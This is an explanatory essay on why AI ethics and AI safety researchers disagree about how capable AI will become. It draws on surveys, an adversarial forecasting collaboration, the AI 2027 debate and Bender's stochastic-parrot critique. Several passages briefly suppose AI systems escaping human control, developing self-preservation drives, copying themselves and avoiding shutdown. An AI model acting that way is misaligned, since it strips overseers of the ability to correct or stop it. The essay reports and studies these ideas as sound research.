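# Why AI ethics and AI safety researchers keep disagreeing about how capable AI will become

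## Who are the two communities, and what do they dispute?

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence can do harm. AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability, labour, power and the harms of systems already in use, such as a résumé filter that marks women down or a benefits decision that applicants cannot contest. AI safety centres on keeping increasingly capable AI under human control and on preventing catastrophe. The worst case its members discuss is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a disaster just as irreversible. Outsiders can mistake the two communities for one field. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who took leave from the University of Texas in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, did so until a few months earlier, when he learned that the two groups "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled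 relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the remark overly pointed but truer than one might wish.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree about many things, but they keep returning to how capable AI will become. Capability here means what a system can reliably do, regardless of whether it understands anything. Many AI safety researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) and plan for its arrival, while many AI ethics researchers regard that expectation as hype. AGI is roughly AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary and some people doubt that the term refers to anything.

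### Separate origins

AI ethics took its present form in the mid-2010s. It grew out of work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies make and use science, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, findings of racial bias in facial recognition and sentencing software gave the new field much of its energy. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning ran for about four years before a full peer-reviewed conference succeeded it, opening at New York University on 23 February 2018. The organisers expected more than 450 people, according to a press release (ACM FAccT, 2018). They renamed the conference FAccT straight after the 2020 meeting, according to ACM FAccT's *Sponsors and Supporters* page.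 AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, also began in 2018, and these two conferences remain the field's main venues.

The best-known figure in the AI ethics community is probably Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team and now runs the independent Distributed AI Research Institute. In June 2026 she told Satyanarayana (*Timnit Gebru*, 2026) that the AI field was "corporate-driven and sloppy". Margaret Mitchell worked with Gebru on model cards, the short documents that now commonly accompany an AI model and describe its intended uses and limits. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Safiya Umoja Noble, Ruha Benjamin and Cathy O'Neil have written for years about how software reproduces social inequities. According to the 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, which largely sides with the ethics community,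 many of the community's leaders are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, and they often know what it is like to be harmed by an algorithm.

AI safety has older and less academic origins than AI ethics. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly efficient machines might come to dominate people, which Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* treats as an early statement of the worry. Justen's account starts around 1995 with a mailing list called the Extropians, whose members were mostly eager for superhuman AI. Its contributors included Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1998 still wanted to reach the "Singularity" as fast as possible. By 2001 Yudkowsky was working on how to make such a machine benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. His blog led to LessWrong, an online forum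 about rationality that took AGI seriously long before most universities did.

The other strand is effective altruism, a philosophy and social network concerned with using evidence and reason to do the most good. It began with global poverty and moved towards threats to humanity's whole future. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made advanced AI an official focus in 2016. It has since put more than $530 million into that area, according to Justen, whose employer it also funds. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe the result as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of those ways: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

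That description fits AI safety less well than it once did. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, publicly joined the cause in 2023. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding from bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute overtook philanthropic funding around the same year. Much of the research comes from companies that also build frontier systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The field still has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and new work often appears first as preprints and forum posts.

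*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers, all from the FAccT and AIES conferences, with those of 1,780 safety papers from an earlier survey and from 35 organisations and various individual researchers. Ethics papers most often dealt with bias in automated decisions, followed by the lack of good measures of fairness. Algorithmic management at work and the absence of any way to appeal a decision appeared almost only in ethics papers. Safety papers dealt with systems that break down on unfamiliar inputs, learn the wrong goal from a badly specified reward, or can't be monitored properly. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in designing studies, which safety researchers hardly ever did. Safety researchers inspected the written reasoning of AI models for signs of trouble, a method absent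 from the ethics papers.

Both groups want AI systems to be explainable. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that someone can be held accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers want them to help prevent the failure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found shared interests in governance, data provenance and unreliable benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems), and the wording of safety papers has been drifting towards that of ethics papers. This drift should be interpreted cautiously, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike, and they left out blog posts, where much of the safety debate takes place.

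AI safety can be defined as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include most of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition simple and appealing, but point out that safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their field more narrowly. In the dispute between the two communities, "AI safety" has this narrower meaning.

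### From 2016 to 2026

For most of the 2010s the two communities developed in parallel with little contact, apart from an occasional exchange in the press about whether superintelligence deserved attention. In 2020 Google fired Gebru in a dispute over a paper on the costs and biases of large language models, the text-predicting systems that later powered ChatGPT. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) attributes the dismissal to the paper.

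ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and AI ethics researchers replied sharply. Later that spring the Center for AI Safety released a statement that opened with "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

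The letters also provoked people who belonged to neither community. "Effective accelerationists" wanted AI to advance as fast as possible and called catastrophic risk a fantasy. The group Justen calls the Tech Right adopted their outlook. It has allies in the Trump White House, where it clashed with a populist wing around Steve Bannon that distrusts technology companies. In June 2026, Jasmine Sun, a writer who follows these circles, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi about the rise of "AI populists", who see AI as another way for corporate elites to concentrate power.

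Industry leaders also disagree with each other. Within two weeks in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a federally overseen body to test models before release, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia defended openly downloadable models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions written for the American broadcaster NPR that September, starts from the premise that the debate has many sides, rather than two.

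### Five claims in one quarrel

When someone says that AGI is coming and that the world should prepare for it, they are making at least five claims. People attack or defend these claims together, often without saying which one they mean.

1. **General AI is a coherent idea.** A person who denies this thinks that "intelligence" names a loose collection of abilities with no common scale, so that asking when machines will reach the human level makes little sense. Whether anyone can quantify intelligence is on Bristow and colleagues' list of open disagreements.
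2. **It is possible in principle.** Häggström argues that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, and that engineers should be able to match what evolution did, with the brain as a template. The main way to resist is to hold that intelligence can exist only in living things.
3. **Current methods can reach it.** The methods in question are large neural networks, trained on enormous amounts of data and then refined by further training. One can think AGI perfectly possible and still expect this road to stop short of it.
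4. **It will come soon.** In 2020 the most ambitious forecast put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024, Häggström reports, estimates had often fallen to single-digit years.
5. **It deserves priority over present harms.** This is a claim about money, attention and duty, and no measurement of a machine can establish it alone.

The claims are only loosely connected. If AGI is coming soon then it is possible, so the fourth claim implies the second. But AGI could arrive soon through a method nobody has invented yet, and current methods could be sufficient but require computing power that is forty years away. A person can also reject the fourth claim and accept the fifth, about priority, if they think a catastrophe would be so large, and the preparations so slow, that work has to start decades ahead.

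A dispute from 2016 shows what happens when people miss this. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never said it was imminent. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) use the episode as an example of two camps misreading each other. They conclude that the men really disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem was at the time. Etzioni's survey was evidence about the fourth claim, but the argument was about the fifth. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng was also talking mostly about priority when he said that he worries about advanced AI no more than about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that nobody could work on the problem productively yet.

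In an invented example, Marta audits the software a city uses to screen tenants, and Tom studies how to monitor AI agents. They sit on a panel with one grant left to give. Both think that AGI is a meaningful idea and that today's methods will produce it in less than ten years. Marta wants the money to go to tenants whom the software has wrongly refused. She argues that their loss is certain and the remedy is known, and that a city that can't hold a vendor accountable for a screening tool won't be able to hold the owner of a far more powerful system accountable. Tom agrees with her about the tenants, but he argues that a society can still correct that kind of injustice, whereas it may get no second chance after losing control of AI, and hardly anyone is working on that risk.

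Suppose Tom now produces a test result in which an AI system beats specialists at their own work. Marta is unmoved because she had already accepted that systems would get this good, and the result doesn't help her decide where the grant should go. If Tom mistakes her reaction for denial, he will come back next month with a better test result and get the same response. Marta can make a similar mistake by concluding that Tom does not care about the tenants.

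Hinton actually holds a position close to Tom's. He has called for urgent action on bias and discrimination while describing the prospect of AI replacing humans as the more serious threat. Which groups agree also depends on the claim. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* divides the field into "boosters", "doomers" and "realists", and observes that the first two agree that something like AGI may be only a few years off, but disagree about whether that is dangerous. Boosters and realists agree that existential risk should not be a big worry now, even though they disagree about how fast AI is moving.

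### Is the divide real?

One could fairly object that the two camps described above don't exist. Bristow and colleagues call the binary false and describe both sides as caricatures, which still do harm because people who believe in them start to act accordingly. The labels are also misleading. Bias will not go away in the short term, discrimination by a police algorithm is a safety issue for the person it picks out, and concern for future generations is itself an ethical position. People on both sides hold many different combinations of views on open models, corporate power and whether anyone can choose the pace of technology. The dispute is heated enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals.

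Prunkl and Whittlestone had made a related case four years earlier against sorting the field into "near-term" and "long-term" research. They argued that these terms mix up how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are, all of which are matters of degree. For example, today's welfare and credit systems might entrench inequality for generations, which would be a long-term problem caused by present technology and fits neither camp's stereotype. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own work roughly in this area, partly because so few others were working on it. Häggström would drop the terms altogether, since an event that many experts expect within a decade is hardly long-term.

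Many researchers work on both kinds of problem, though most still write papers with people from their own side. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists to bring the two communities together. Some AGI sceptics belong to neither community. Justen puts Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton in this group. They argue that AI is a "normal" technology, as transformative as electricity or the internet but not on its way to becoming a superintelligence. Many academic computer scientists also doubt that AGI is near but haven't joined a movement about it.

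The two-camp picture describes individual researchers poorly, and the conference where a paper appeared is not a reliable guide to what its author believes. Bristow and colleagues criticize the division at length, but they think the groups still differ on how likely AI is to escape human control, and that this difference is arguably near the root of the dispute. People on the safety side generally think that, if development continues, someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people on the ethics side tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future, if it exists at all. Bristow and colleagues trace several other disagreements back to this one, including those over urgency, funding, which regulations are proportionate, and whether the other side is arguing in good faith.

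## How much of the quarrel is about capabilities?

If the two communities mainly disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, events should eventually settle much of the argument, but better evidence about AI won't settle much if they mainly disagree about what deserves attention. Researchers have tried to find out which is the case by surveying experts and breaking their arguments into parts.

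The results suggest that disputes about catastrophic risk from AI are more about forecasts and causes than about values. Near-term capabilities seem to be a fairly small part of these disputes. Opponents often expect similar things of the next few years but disagree about how far AI will later exceed human ability and whether people could still control it. But none of these studies recruited AI ethics researchers as a group, so they are only indirect evidence about what those researchers think.

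### Are current methods enough?

Many AI researchers doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, surveyed its members and others for a report on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

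That figure may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip topics. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. The 76% is evidence about whether current methods can reach AGI, but not about how soon AGI will come. Someone who expects AGI within ten years from a new method, or from current models combined with older techniques, would also say that scaling alone is unlikely to succeed. Many respondents seem to have had a combination in mind. When asked about human-level reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed would have to come from symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic.

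Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put a similar question to a smaller group and separated safety researchers from the rest. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. He set a demanding standard for AGI, defining it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their agreement that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and respondents from industry 2.29.

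The difference fits the usual picture of the dispute, but the evidence about safety researchers is very weak. Only about a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, and most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Every average Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths (3.57 is 25 divided by 7), so the figures probably come from seven people. Even their average was only about halfway between "neutral" and "agree". Both surveys also predate the advances of 2026, and the doubts may well have eased since.

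### Tools or agents

Among Field's respondents, safety researchers and academics disagreed less about the statement on what current methods can do than about three others. This suggests that the quarrel is not mainly about what those methods can do.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
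| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 0.76 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |

With so few safety researchers, the exact order means little. But Field found a similar pattern in which beliefs went together across the whole sample. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would always work, an outlook he calls "AI as a controllable tool". Others, with the outlook he calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The statement about existing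 methods was not among the five with the strongest links, and someone very impressed by what AI can do could still regard it as a tool.

The third statement in the table, "too far away to be worth worrying about", is harder to interpret because it combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities. Among all respondents, 42% agreed with it. Some of them may expect AGI in fifty years and others in fifteen, with both groups thinking that preparing now is pointless.

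Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. For example, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an agent with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

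His own experiment gives the explanation little support. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts, such as an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None of the texts changed respondents' opinions much. But one short reading is a weak test, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if intelligent opponents studied the arguments for weeks.

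### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited eleven "concerned" participants, who were safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, and eleven "sceptics". Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields.

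Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated on a private forum and talked in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

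The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining disagreement well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

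Such stubbornness is fairly common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to fit either group.

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Disbelief in AGI therefore doesn't explain why the sceptics' forecasts were so low. The groups disagreed about what would come after that. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

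Some of this gap is still about capabilities, because the groups had different expectations of how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their general habits of thought also influenced their answers. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in long theoretical arguments.

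Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. They wanted questions that would be answered by 2030, and they and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely each answer was and how likely they would then consider a catastrophe by 2100. The researchers could use these estimates to calculate how much each question should narrow the disagreement on average.

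One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer should reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. Many questions about AI capabilities were worse cruxes, as were questions about the near-term economy. Evidence that would change one group's views would often not change the other's. The sceptics mostly wanted to know about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group wanted to know how research on aligning AI would go.

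There is a reason to expect a reduction as small as 5%, even though it sounds like a failure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. Several answers together might also reduce the disagreement more than any one alone, but the project could not measure how the questions were related.

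A bigger limitation of the study as evidence about AI ethics and AI safety is that nearly all of its sceptics were forecasters with no particular connection to AI ethics. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly about extinction, and Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, suggested many of the concerned participants. The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, so they are a poor stand-in for researchers who consider the whole idea of AGI to be hype. Capabilities could therefore account for more of the quarrel between the two communities than of the quarrel between these 22 people.

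### Agreement about the next few years

A later meeting between more prominent opponents had a similar result. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and then transforming the world very quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan made the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. That July, some of the authors attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) then set out what both sides accepted.

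Both sides thought AI might beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be surprised if, at the end of 2029, it still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. They thought "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029, defining it as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI did arrive within a decade, the world would no longer be normal.

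The statement, which the magazine Asterisk published, also makes clear where they disagreed. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the abilities they are supposed to measure. An AI system could therefore beat people on a programming test without being able to replace programmers. The *AI 2027* team accepts that there is a gap between test scores and real usefulness, but thinks it is smaller and regards some tests as good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Their median dates for strong AGI fell between 2030 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan think that nobody will build it in a laboratory by scaling up language models, because such a system would have to learn from the real world, which would slow it down. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

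AI ethics and AI safety researchers disagree about how far AI capabilities will go, how fast and by what methods, but they agree on a good deal of policy. Both want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both also think current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems.

The near-term agreement was narrow, because the *AI 2027* team only barely accepted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. It also came from people who wanted to find common ground, and Kapoor and Narayanan are AGI sceptics rather than typical members of the AI ethics community. Even so, the example helps separate two questions that people often treat as one, because it shows that opponents can expect almost the same test results for the next three years and still disagree completely about what those results mean for the next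 thirty years.

### Forecasts or values?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure directly what kinds of claims divide people. They used AI models to analyse what each guest argued about AI risk in 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which scientists, entrepreneurs and others talk about technology for hours.

The models first summarised each guest's views and then broke the arguments into conclusions and premises. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The models also added premises that a speaker seemed to take for granted. Next they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for claims that could not both be true. Finally, they separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if another disagreement were resolved. Two models did each task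 independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

For existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about values. Koçak and colleagues compared these shares with how often speakers used each kind of premise. Forecasts were 10.7% of the premises, so they accounted for more than twice their share of the root disagreements. Values were 16.6% of the premises and accounted for less than their share.

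The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that catastrophic risks are overstated and that engineers can manage them step by step. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Neither regards extinction as acceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. They also disagree about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, and they would still disagree about this even if they agreed about every future test score.

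The sources of disagreement vary by topic. Forecasts accounted for 47.8% of the root disagreements about jobs, where guests argued over whether new work would replace the old as it had in the past. In arguments about AI and human relationships, about a third of the disagreements were about values. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objected that real human contact is better than AI companions, without disputing the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda's evidence that they reduce loneliness. That part of the sample was small, however, and the higher share of disagreements about values was not statistically significant.

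There are good reasons to be careful with the low figure for values. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the podcast favours scientific and technological arguments. Two doctoral students checked the models' work and accepted 196 of 200 argument chains without reservation, but they worked from AI-written summaries, so they could not have noticed a value judgement that a summary had left out. They also did not check the later step, in which the models classified the disagreements.

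Koçak and colleagues reply that the models did recover unstated values, and that the adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion after months of contact between opponents. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker than it looks because Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to explain why they gave different probabilities of catastrophe. People with very different values can agree on a probability, so values could play little part in the answers.

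More importantly, Koçak and colleagues only compared arguments about the same topic. They could find disagreements about whether AI will cause extinction or destroy jobs, but could easily miss a disagreement about which of these topics people should be discussing, like the one between Marta and Tom in the earlier example. Some of Field's respondents raised this point when he asked about misconceptions. One wrote that the most pressing risk was unethical corporations rather than an evil AI, and another pointed to slow structural harms such as growing inequality.

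Different forecasts don't have to lead to different priorities either. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". If most sceptics thought like this, the two sides could work on those policies without agreeing on the exact probability.

### What do AI ethics researchers expect?

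None of the studies above asked people who publish at FAccT or AIES for their forecasts, which would be the direct way to answer this question. Field's groups were academics, industry professionals, safety researchers and a small "other" category. Some of the academics may have been ethics researchers, but readers can't tell from the results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did study authors from the two conferences, but they compared the subjects of papers, and a paper on biased hiring software doesn't indicate when its author expects AGI.

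The AAAI survey comes a little closer because it asked about ethics and safety, subjects that 67.5% of respondents considered relevant to their own research. But this figure combines the two communities with many people who belong to neither. Most respondents (55.63%) also thought that those working on short-term ethical concerns and those working on long-term risks should coordinate better, but this doesn't show how capable they expect AI to become.

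AI ethics researchers may not think like the average academic. They could be more sceptical, if they have seen many products fail to do what the vendor promised, or less interested in how capable AI will become. The AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, led by Russell and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, treats willingness to speculate about the future as a major source of the split. Academic researchers learned to avoid predictions after several periods in which AI had been oversold and lost support. Some researchers concerned with present harms also avoided them because they suspected companies of talking about extreme futures to make their products seem important and to distract from the damage they were already doing.

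Declining to forecast for these reasons is not the same as predicting that AGI is far away. A survey would have to offer "I don't think anyone can say" as an answer and count it separately from "not this century". It would also need a separate question about priorities, so that respondents who expect AGI in ten years but still want the money spent on tenants could say both.

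## Why do many AI ethics researchers doubt that general AI is coming?

Nobody has surveyed AI ethics researchers about AGI, so the best guide to their doubts is what they publish. There are several kinds of doubt, and a person can hold one without the others. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote the paper at the centre of Gebru's dismissal from Google. She denies both that language models understand anything and that "AI" names a real kind of technology. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist, distrusts the tests meant to show progress and has collected cases of products that failed. Some cognitive scientists and philosophers have tried to prove that AGI is impossible. Others accept that AI is improving quickly but expect society to adopt it slowly.

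### Form and meaning

In 2020 the best-known language models were BERT and GPT-2, and researchers had begun to write that such models "understood" text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, roughly what the speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression means working out that intent from it. If someone types "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, which is not part of the text.

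They illustrated the point with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies to A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

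Small talk goes well, because A only expects replies that fit the conversation. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. O has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" with any object, so it can't build the catapult or see what might go wrong. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to in similar situations, and A may well be satisfied. Finally an angry bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O can't give any useful advice. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

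On this account, A alone had been making sense of O's messages. More eavesdropping would not have helped O, because the cable never carried what O lacked. Likewise, a model cannot learn to execute programs if it is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, but is never shown what any program does when it runs.

The story combines a claim about meaning, that O doesn't know what a coconut is, with a claim about behaviour, that O will eventually give itself away. Only the second claim limits what a system can do. Bender and Koller defended it by arguing that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner doesn't need to memorise replies if it can find the regularities behind them. Writing about bears, sticks and ropes contains a lot of information about how those things behave, even for a reader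 who has never encountered one. Bender and Koller also expected that no pure language model could work out "three plus five", but later models could.

They came close to making this distinction themselves. Some systems had begun to learn translation from separate texts in two languages, without any paired examples. They wrote that if these systems ever matched those trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their thesis. But they suggested that such a result might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could respond in the same way to success at any other task. Perhaps writing software or breaking into a bank's computers doesn't require understanding either, in which case a lack of understanding wouldn't prevent an AI from doing them.

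Training has changed as well. The thesis covers systems that learn only by predicting strings of text, and Bender and Koller accepted that richer data could make a difference. They agreed, for example, that a system could conceivably learn what Java code means if it could use unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a certain input. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training reinforces those that score well. In programming, the score often comes from running the code, which gives the model feedback on whether the code works. O had no comparable way to build a catapult and test it.

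A sceptic can answer that this method helps only where answers can be checked automatically, and that nobody has an automatic check for whether a benefits appeal was judged correctly. This is a serious doubt about how far the method will extend, but it has to be tested by experiment, because the nature of language no longer gives us reason to conclude that the method must fail.

### The parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, gave the idea its famous name a year later. A stochastic parrot is a system that stitches together bits of language from its training data without reference to meaning. Most of the paper was about other problems. Bender (2026) summarised it for a lecture audience in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, listing environmental and financial costs, badly documented data full of dominant viewpoints, and synthetic text that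 can mislead people or reproduce oppression. None of these harms depends on the models staying weak, and some could grow as the models improve, since better text misleads more people.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" caught on. In December 2022, Sam Altman of OpenAI tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) interprets the tweet as an attempt to weaken the phrase's criticism by claiming that people work in a similar way.

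Bender's view of the models themselves has hardly softened. In the article she compares today's chatbots to ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. People confided in ELIZA, and its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Bender accepts that modern systems are far more complex, but holds that they too only manipulate linguistic form. She argues that readers supply the meaning, because making sense of language always involves imagining a mind behind it.

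Bender explains impressive test results the same way. She argues that claims about "capabilities" (her quotation marks) are extrapolations from a finite set of test questions, and are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces the right answers. What testers call reasoning may just be a model repeatedly outputting likely next words. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball.

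Taken literally, that comparison is wrong, because a system that was right only by chance would do no better than guessing. She may mean that nothing in the system is directed at producing true answers, so the same process produces both right and wrong ones. That could be the case even if the system were right 99 times out of 100.

Whether her demand for a theory is reasonable depends on the question. A cognitive scientist who wants to explain reasoning needs a theory, but someone who wants to know whether a model can find security flaws mainly needs to know how often it finds them. Similarly, doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. A theory would still help predict where a model will fail, which is hard to learn from an average score.

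The public argument has mostly been about understanding. In the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, Bender debated whether chatbots really understand with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the lead author of a paper that claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in a language model. Answering that question would not have settled what the next chatbot could do.

### Does "AI" refer to anything?

Bender also has a more basic objection, to the first of the five claims in the quarrel, that general AI is a coherent idea. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for a grant proposal because he and his colleagues needed a label that covered several different problems and would appeal to a funder. Bender regards it as a marketing term from the start. People have since applied it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend products and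 match photographs of faces. In her view, these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and the shared name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn anything. If she is right, it is unclear what people are disagreeing about when they argue over how capable "AI" will become.

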